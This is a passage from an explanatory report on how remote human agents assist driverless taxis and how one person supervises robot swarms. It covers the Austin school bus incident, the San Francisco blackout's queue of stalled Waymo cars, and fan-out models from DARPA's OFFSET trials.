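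According to the letters, staff at different companies also judge different things. Motional's car stops and sends the agent its proposed plan, which the agent accepts or replaces with another. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres that a vehicle is not usually permitted to make. Zoox's staff can see the car's planned action. In all three cases the agent knows what the car will do after a reply. An agent who is asked about a fact, such as which lane the cones close, may have to guess what the car will do with the answer.

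All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Markey's office takes this as a sign that the cars may depend on people more than the advertising suggests. McNamara says the raw number of requests would mislead, because the car resolves most of them itself, and that the details are a trade secret. May Mobility adds that companies count remote sessions differently. Motional came closest to answering. It said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 per cent, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

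Waymo's published figures give a rough upper limit on how often its cars ask for help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 agent-hours a week, and the fleet drove about four million miles a week in February, or about 340 miles for each agent-hour. If every answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, each agent could answer 120 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate is surely much lower, and the limit is too loose to show whether a car needs help twice a day or on every trip.

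Even an exact rate of requests would not show how often the answers are wrong. A company whose cars ask often may run a safer service than one whose cars seldom ask, if its cars receive more reliable answers. None of the seven companies published an error rate.

### The case that advice is not control

The companies distinguish firmly between advising a car and driving it, for good reasons. A remote driver with a frozen picture may hit something, whereas a car that only takes advice can carry on or pull over when the connection fails. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck should be just as safe if a specialist never responds, since it can leave the motorway by itself. This separation also gives some protection against intruders, because someone who broke into the advice channel would not control the steering or the brakes.

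Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends the practice as good design. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and lorry drivers ring their fleet managers, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. A car that never asked for help would either stop at every unusual row of cones or drive on with unwarranted confidence. Miller also argues that software will never handle everything, and that about 40,000 people a year die on American roads in the meantime. This argument is partly supported by Waymo's own data, which show that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

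Miller nevertheless faults the companies for saying so little about their remote staff. Waymo has opened its programme to one outside body, the certification company TÜV SÜD. In 2025 TÜV SÜD audited the training and daily work of Waymo's agents, with a visit of several days to one centre, and confirmed that they followed a guideline from an industry consortium. Such an audit can establish that agents train properly and do not drive the cars, but it reveals little about how often a certified agent gives a wrong answer.

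The companies' main assurance is that the car makes the final decision, so a bad answer should do no harm. In Miller's example with the cones, the agent reports that the left lane is open, and the software checks whether it can see that lane clearly and whether anything is in it. If the sensor data contradicts the answer, the car asks again or stays put.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

By January 2026, Waymo taxis had repeatedly passed Austin's school buses illegally. The district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing while the stop arms are out. According to The Robot Report, officials counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. In one case, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem.

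Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Waymo's own monitoring found the first case on 22 September. Twelve citations followed before the company finished installing a correction on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its corrections sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service.

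NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the January case largely from video. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 mph.

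An empty Waymo Jaguar was coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, and it was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop, and none of them hit anybody.

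The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer or published how long the agent looked, what the screen showed, or whether the agent understood that "No" would release the car. One guess is that the four cars that passed before the answer made the agent think the bus was not loading. Another is that the agent glanced at the video while the flashing lights were dark, as they are for part of each cycle, though a stop arm stays out the whole time.

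The NTSB has not yet published a final report. It calls its account preliminary, and its investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

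Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, at one of the centres with the shorter delay, and probably held an American licence. Any delay would also have mattered less because the car was standing still and the signals on the bus stayed active throughout. Moving the Philippine jobs to the United States would not have changed this answer.

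### Why the power to reject the answer did not help

A car can reject an agent's advice only if it has other evidence to weigh against it. In Waymo's cyclist video, the software had plenty of evidence because it had detected the cyclist and could predict where the bicycle was heading. In Austin, the car's question suggests that the software had no firm estimate of the signals' state, although the NTSB has not published that estimate. When the software's estimate is weak, it treats a contradictory answer as the information it asked for rather than as an error, so the check on the agent is weakest when the car most needs advice.

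The type of question also mattered. McNamara promises that the car will refuse unsafe path suggestions, and the car can usually check a path for physical obstacles, such as a cyclist or a wall. The Austin agent instead told the car what the lights and arms on a bus meant, and the car's own planner decided what to do. The lane past the bus was apparently clear, so the sensors detected no reason to stay. Christopher Nalevanko, the general counsel of Zoox, assured Markey that his company's taxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can reject such guidance only to the extent that its software interprets the situation correctly.

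Waymo noted in its recall report that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while they drove past stopped buses. This helps protect people, but it can't replace stopping. In Santa Monica, eleven days after the Austin incident, the nine-year-old girl came out quickly from between two vehicles in a queue, and the Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her. A child may step out from in front of a bus in the same way, and a rule that keeps traffic stopped protects the child before any sensor can see them.

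So the car had final authority on paper, but in practice the agent made the decision. The software still controlled steering, braking and obstacle avoidance, but it had asked the agent what the bus's signals meant, and it followed the answer. Markey's office is right that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance, but the fault may not lie in the software's ability to reject advice, because Waymo's cars may reliably reject obstructed paths and still accept a false statement about a bus.

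One remedy is the continuous monitoring that Shi and colleagues require when advice may have removed some of the car's own protection. An agent who had kept watching the Austin car for another ten seconds might have noticed the stop arms as the car moved off and could have told it to stop. This monitoring would take staff time on every such request and bring back some of the weaknesses of continuous watching, though ten seconds is a short time to stay alert.

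### How far to trust one answer

A worked example shows how the car could have used the answer. The numbers are illustrative, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published real ones. Suppose the software gives a 70 per cent probability that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no.

Imagine 10,000 stops like this one. The signals are active in 7,000 of them, and the agent wrongly answers "No" in 2 per cent of those, or 140. They are inactive in the other 3,000, and the agent correctly answers "No" in 98 per cent, or 2,940. The car therefore receives 3,080 answers of "No", and the share that are wrong is

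140 ÷ 3,080 ≈ 4.5%.

When an agent who is right 98 per cent of the time answers "No", there is thus still nearly one chance in twenty that children are boarding. This is higher than the agent's 2 per cent error rate because active signals were already more likely than not when the car asked, so a larger share of the "No" answers are errors.

Whether 4.5 per cent is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting behind it. With a probability *p* that the signals are active, driving on has an expected cost of 100 × *p*, and waiting has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

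*p* = 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%.

The car should wait if the risk is above about 1 per cent. One "No" leaves the risk at 4.5 per cent, so one answer is not enough. If a second agent answers the same question independently, both agents wrongly say "No" in about 2.8 of the 7,000 active cases and correctly say "No" in about 2,881 of the others. That leaves a risk of about 0.1 per cent, so the car can go.

The car would not always need two answers. With the same agents and the same consequences for errors, one "No" is enough whenever the software's own estimate starts below about 33 per cent. One answer would also be enough at 70 per cent if agents were wrong less than about once in 230 times. A company could set its rules this way for each type of question, and ask twice only where the software already rates danger as likely and an error would be serious.

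The second answer helps less if both agents make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose half of the errors come from video that would fool anyone, for instance because glare hides the lights. Two answers of "No" then leave a risk of about 2.4 per cent, which is still too high. A second agent with a different camera angle, or with footage from a few seconds earlier, would reduce the risk more than one who sees the same picture.

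Waiting also gives the car more evidence, because the arms usually fold in and the bus drives away quite soon, which settles the question. A car that treats "No" as one piece of evidence can keep watching the bus and weigh what it sees. If the software treats the answer as settled, it ignores the remaining 4.5 per cent. Waymo has not published which approach its cars use.

### Who should check that it is fixed

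A rule for weighing answers is still the company's own, and the school bus cases have led critics to ask for checks that the company does not control. Koopman counts two failed corrections and asks how anyone outside Waymo can know that the next one works, and who should decide when a fleet must stop operating. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. According to Koopman, a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests something like a points system, in which repeated dangerous behaviour would force a company to withdraw its cars from the conditions where that behaviour occurs.

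Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and five other vehicles did so on East Oltorf Street. Waymo has maintained that its cars were better than people at this from the beginning, while Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because they would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, as well as how many they passed.

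The evidence also depends heavily on which cities have cameras on their school buses. Most of the reports came from Austin because its buses record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depended more on someone witnessing a violation. A city without bus cameras might have had the same problem without knowing it.

The NTSB can investigate in depth and publish lessons for the whole industry, but its recommendations are not binding. NHTSA can press for a recall. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software correction was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. Opening the inquiry does not mean the agency has found that the correction failed, and NHTSA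 has kept the total number of incidents confidential. An incident like the one in January would count against the correction even though it followed an agent's answer, so the agency will have to distinguish software errors from bad advice.

Waymo replied that its cars have improved significantly around school buses and have received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not verify this. If true, it is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and cars are cited only for violations that a camera or police officer records.

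Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill with standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long the delay may be and what companies must report. The reporting rules look the most useful given the Austin case, where neither distance nor delay seems to have played a part. If companies had to publish how many answers their agents give and how many are wrong, outsiders could at least compare the quality of the advice across companies.

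## Many robots asking for help at once in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, about three weeks before the Waymo taxi in Austin received a wrong answer, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Many Waymo taxis in the city waited a long time for answers to their requests for help.

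Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. At some junctions, though, a car first asked a remote assistance agent to confirm that it could go. By evening, these requests were arriving faster than agents could answer them, and cars stood waiting in the road.

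### How the evening went

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses driverless passenger services. The company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55.

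*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, includes city records of trouble earlier in the day. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo taxi blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for more crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 met a disabled taxi on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 a dispatcher called Waymo about a taxi blocking the way to another fire, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

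The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. This may be because a company that stops taking bookings still has to get its cars to a depot or a parking space, and in a blackout the route may lead through more dark signals. Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told city supervisors in March that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That is a fair reason to finish trips already under way, but a weaker reason to accept new ones after 5 pm.

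It is also unclear to what extent the suspension was Waymo's own idea. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer said the number of stopped cars was confidential, and the judge asked, "How?" (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). Three weeks later the company released the number voluntarily. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its taxis spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The state defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly describes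 the events as more than 1,500 separate cars.

Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders moved a car in two instances. SFMTA found at least four such instances. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance".

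The total of 1,593 is hard to interpret, because it includes stops in ordinary congestion and Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number was probably higher.

Neither set of figures shows how long the cars were stopped. Waymo reports durations to the state confidentially, and its representatives declined to give them at the March hearing, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The longest delay in the city's records is 41 minutes, for a public transit vehicle stuck behind a taxi.

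Waymo also runs a telephone hotline for first responders, which the same surge slowed down. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

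### Why a sensible check became the bottleneck

Waymo introduced the confirmation request early in its deployment, when it had few cars, and set the software to err on the side of asking. With a small fleet and an occasional broken light, this delays a car by only a few seconds. The company says the approach had worked in smaller outages.

A small staff can help many cars on request because the cars seldom need help at the same moment. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help about once per hour of driving and that each call takes a minute. On average, about 16 agents are busy. If the requests are independent, a staff of 30 will almost always be enough. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) plans a pool of remote supervisors in roughly this way. It models requests as a Poisson process, in which each arrives independently of the others, and finds the smallest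 staff that keeps the chance of everyone being busy below a chosen limit.

A blackout breaks the assumption that cars ask for help independently, since one cause makes every car in the district unsure at the same time. Spare agents who cover chance variation in the number of requests can't cover a jump in the average. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote support centre that receives many requests at once, but its batches come from sending one car's problem to many people rather than from many cars needing help at once, as in San Francisco.

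### A queue of 720 cars

An example with illustrative numbers shows how badly a queue can grow. Take 1,000 cars in a blackout, each of which needs help after 180 seconds of driving, and 70 agents who take 60 seconds per call. With every agent busy, the staff finish

70 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.17 calls per second.

Each finished call releases one car, which then drives for 180 seconds. The number of cars moving at any moment is therefore

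(70 ÷ 60) × 180 = 210.

Agents are helping another 70, and the remaining 720 are waiting. The queue moves at 1.17 cars a second, so each car waits about 617 seconds, or ten minutes, for every three minutes of driving.

| Change | Moving | Being served | Waiting | Average wait | Needed to end the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 70 | 720 | 10.3 minutes | – |
| Calls take 30 seconds | 420 | 70 | 510 | 3.6 minutes | Calls of about 13 seconds |
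| 140 agents | 420 | 140 | 440 | 3.1 minutes | 250 agents |
| Help needed after 360 seconds | 420 | 70 | 510 | 7.3 minutes | Help needed after about 13 minutes |

Each change doubles the number of moving cars, but none comes close to clearing the queue. Hiring looks like the least practical remedy, because the fleet occupies only 16 agents on a normal day and a company that kept 250 on duty would be paying most of them to wait. Thirteen seconds is very little time for an agent to judge a junction. Reducing requests would cost less than hiring if the cars can manage without the answers. Taking cars off the road early would also cost less, because 70 agents could keep up with 280 cars. The last point supports Koopman's view of the late suspension.

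The example is not a reconstruction of 20 December, since its figure of 70 agents is Waymo's worldwide count from February 2026, and those agents also covered other cities. Even so, 70 people taking a minute per call can answer 4,200 requests an hour. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals in the whole day and asked about only some of them, so a simple shortage of staff probably doesn't explain the whole backlog. Far fewer agents may have been free, or calls may have taken much longer than a minute. Something may also have wasted the agents' time or slowed their connection to the cars.

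### Was the mobile network to blame?

A bystander can't tell whether a stopped car has lost its connection or is waiting for a remote agent. Extra agents would shorten the wait, but they can't help a car with no signal, which needs another way to connect, such as a second mobile network.

Outside experts first suspected network problems. Axios reported that the outage had knocked out cellular service as well as traffic lights. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) quoted a Waymo spokesperson who attributed delayed confirmations to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity". In its account the next day and in its January filing, Waymo mentioned only the spike in requests and the backlog.

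The surge in requests is well established if Waymo's account is accurate. The only evidence of connection problems is one statement that the company has neither repeated nor withdrawn, and nobody outside Waymo can say how many cars had them. Most cars eventually drove on by themselves, which suggests that the connection usually worked or came back.

### Cars that block each other

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith's commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considers two more explanations. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. Smith has seen companies in this industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he warns can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those a staff shortage would cause.

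Smith was struck that some robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday were blocking others. Freeing one car may mean moving another first, which is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car as independent. If five taxis are stuck in a lane at a dark signal, an agent who answers the third one wastes the call, because that car still can't move and may soon send another request. If this happens often, the staff free fewer than 1.17 cars a second, just when demand is highest. This could explain part of the gap between the example and the actual backlog, though Waymo has published nothing to confirm it.

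Human drivers make a cluster of stalled Waymos worse. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist quoted by Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, said people will drive around one, but several stacked together look dangerous.

A better system would first answer any car in the path of an ambulance, then the car at the front of a blocked line. It would need a view of the whole fleet, whereas Waymo's agents take the next request from a general pool. According to SFCTA, Waymo said it was creating a form of triage for operational problems. Whether this accounts for cars that block one another is unknown.

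### What a car should do when nobody answers

Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. The confirmation check at dark signals evidently worked differently, since cars wait there until an agent has dealt with the request, according to the January filing. Waiting is cautious if the answer takes five seconds, but after several minutes the car is an obstacle, and waiting longer does not make the junction any safer to cross.

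A time limit on waiting for help would work both when the queue is long and when the connection is lost, because the car can apply it without contacting anybody. When the time runs out, the car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop, turn onto another street or pull over. None of these is always possible, and a car hemmed in by traffic may be unable to do any of them, so it would have to decide early.

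Smith wants the engineering standard J3016 to set a minimum for how safe a stop must be to count as a "minimal risk condition". He says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3 of the standard's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system provides its own fallback. A level 3 system depends on that person being available, and on 20 December the people the cars were asking for help were busy.

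### Letting cars go without asking

Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the supervisors that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision about a district thus replaces hundreds of answers about single junctions. That decision is probably better informed too, because an agent looking at one dark light can't easily tell whether a bulb or a substation has failed, while a hundred such requests from the same neighbourhood leave little doubt that the power is out across the area.

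The cars lose a second opinion in exchange. A working signal can look dark because of glare, or because only the side facing the car has failed. In the second case the crossing traffic has a green light and will not stop, so treating the junction as a four-way stop could be deadly. A confirmed blackout makes both explanations less likely, so it seems reasonable for cars to ask less often there. The risk of mistaking a working signal for a dark one is greatest at the edges of the region and where power has just come back. Police officers directing traffic by hand, as some did that day, also complicate the car's decision. A mistake in marking the region would mislead every car in it, rather than just one as an agent's mistake does.

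The check's safety benefit depends on how often an agent's reply changed what the car would have done, which Waymo has not published. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how often this happened, because they include crossings that an agent had confirmed.

Whether a car should ask for help also depends on the length of the queue. If a reply takes five seconds, a car that is 99 per cent sure that a junction is safe to enter may as well ask. If a reply takes ten minutes, the car could block a fire engine while it waits, which could do more harm than asking was likely to prevent. As waiting times rise, the software could therefore require more doubt before asking, while still keeping the car out of any junction that looks dangerous. Marking a blackout region is a crude version of this, with one threshold for ordinary days and another for blackouts.

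Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had improved its staffing capacity for major incidents, but he gave no numbers. They also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars on the spot.

### Other mass stoppages in 2026

Marking blackouts doesn't help when cars get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, as crowds left a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people reported losing phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman described two separate causes. A car without communications can't get help, and even when cars can communicate, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 of them at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service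 in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November, after several taxis could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic.

The largest comparable case outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at once, some on overpasses, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure. If they were right, the shared cause was in the service rather than the streets, and better remote advice might not have helped. There were too few people available who could reach the cars. The Republic reported that one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came and the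 passenger got out alone.

China responded by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles and halting expansion, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In the United States, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with local agencies.

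Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill could measure what the queueing example assumed, such as how long a call takes when hundreds of cars request help at once. It could also combine the two causes, because an earthquake, the emergency that both Koopman and San Francisco's planners have in mind, might knock out the traffic lights and the phone network together.

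## One person supervising many robots in swarm trials and drone delivery

Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 cars to one agent suits cars that rarely need human help, and rarely at the same time. Robotics researchers have studied a harder job, in which one person assigns tasks to many robots, watches their progress and handles problems. Some of the largest trials took place in mock towns on American army bases. The trials matter for drone delivery because a company saves little on labour if every drone needs its own pilot.

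### A swarm at Fort Campbell

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The last of OFFSET's six field exercises ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to the team that built the swarm, answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

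The robots were small commercial rovers and drones that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They had to search the town for information, find a target and secure it. Printed tags, which a simple camera can read, represented civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Some tags came with radio beacons that could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

The commander worked in an upstairs room and couldn't see the robots. At the start of a shift, the commander launched a mission plan the team had written in advance, then issued further orders, called tactics, such as to survey the outside of a building. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the commander could choose the robots for a tactic or let the software choose them. A program called the dispatcher then passed the order on, and each robot planned its own route. This was a form of continuous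 watching, since the robots acted by themselves and the commander could stop or recall them.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move through. Pointing at a robot showed its equipment, battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its position data was up to date. One person commanded the swarm but needed colleagues to change batteries, watch for danger near the launch area and run the dispatcher.

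The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated robots. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so many fewer were working at any one moment. The team planned to use 118 physical robots the next day, but network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground for the first hour and a half. On 18 November the team deployed its largest physical fleet, 140 robots, but two commanders shared them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a similar attempt by OFFSET's other team, which aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles at the same exercise.

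### Estimating workload from body sensors

Adams and her colleagues tested whether the job overloaded the commander by dividing workload into five parts: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded the commander's speech, and a tabletop meter recorded noise. Separate neural networks turned 30-second stretches of this data into a score for each part, and an algorithm combined the scores into an overall estimate every five seconds.

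The workload scale ran from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less counted as underload, meaning that a person has too little to do and may lose concentration. Over 12 shifts the algorithm produced 12,181 usable estimates. Of these, 377 were in the overload range (about 3 per cent, or roughly 31 minutes out of 17 hours), and none were in the underload range.

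Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The highest score of that shift, 70.23, came while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked over the launch area, and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been put out of action. A later difficult period, lasting 3 minutes 35 seconds, had a similar cause, as the commander was counting the robots that were still active and the drones that needed new batteries.

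The commander's longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November, when hardly any robots were moving. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders to 30 simulated robots through software that wasn't working properly. At least by this measure, a small swarm with a failing network connection was harder on the commander than a busy swarm. A staffing plan based only on the number of robots would not account for the workload these failures create.

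The estimates are fairly rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the team could not measure visual workload and used a fixed average from an earlier model. One of the two commanders rated visual work as the largest part of the job, at 35 per cent of the total, and a fixed average can't show when visual work becomes too much. The noise meter also failed often, and the team filled the gaps with random values drawn from its good readings. Stress probably pushed other scores too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm partly counts as physical effort. Adams and colleagues had also trained their networks on people supervising one simulated aircraft rather than a swarm.

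### What two expert commanders can show

Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped build the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their work showed that experts can do the job, as the team claimed, but we can't infer from it how many newly trained employees could do it, or how well anyone would do it in the second year of a routine job.

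The team also didn't run the same mission with different numbers of robots, such as 20, 50 and 100, so the results don't show how much workload each additional robot adds. Weather, equipment and mission plans changed from shift to shift. The team already knew the town and had mapped it in three dimensions.

Most importantly for oversight, the study measured the commanders' workload but not how many problems they noticed. A commander may have a comfortable workload score because they overlooked a lost robot. To measure detection, the team would have had to plant faults and record how many the commanders found and how quickly.

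### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively handle the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an early version of the calculation. The usual form has two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. Then

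fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it works, the person has time to help six others for 20 seconds each, and then it is the first robot's turn again. The fan-out is

120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

This assumes that the person moves on to the next robot the instant it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting (WT):

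fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot waits 10 seconds before its 20 seconds of help, the fan-out falls to

120 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 5.

Both results are upper limits. In the first example, seven robots keep the person busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five robots that each need 20 seconds out of every 140 take up 71 per cent of the person's time, so a cautious employer would assign no more than four.

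The measured numbers of robots per person are mostly low as well. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found little benefit from using more than about eight simulated robots in a search task. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out (the number of robots one person can control at once) of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan for itself, and 1.66 for one that could not. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, people controlled between one and 12 aircraft.

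### Problems that nobody notices

A robot can wait in a queue, as in San Francisco, because its supervisor is busy with another robot, or it can wait because the supervisor doesn't know it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait in a simulation where 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four attack drones. The drones flew themselves, and the supervisor changed their routes and schedules as new threats and targets appeared.

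The average wait was 264 seconds when the supervisor had missed a problem, against 35 seconds in a queue. Missed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the predicted fan-out dropped by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four levels of automation the supervisor had.

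The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A less automated version warned supervisors of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. It did badly in the harder sessions because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped checking on the drones. Only three people tested each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result suggests that an aid can distract people from the machines it is meant to help them supervise.

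The formula has no separate term for how long the supervisor believes a robot can run by itself, though this belief affects how often they check it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can actually run by itself and how long the supervisor thinks it can. Suppose a robot can manage 120 seconds but its supervisor thinks it can manage only 60. The supervisor returns twice as often as necessary, and the fan-out in the first example falls from seven to four. If the supervisor thinks it can manage 240 seconds, the robot may be in trouble for two minutes before anyone looks. The paper also found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and that the error grows with the gap between belief and ability.

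The formula also assumes that the robots are alike, work independently and need help at regular intervals. Robots that share airspace or a mobile network do not work independently. At Fort Campbell, when many robots were sent out at once, a large number of them typically blocked one another.

### Commanding groups by goal

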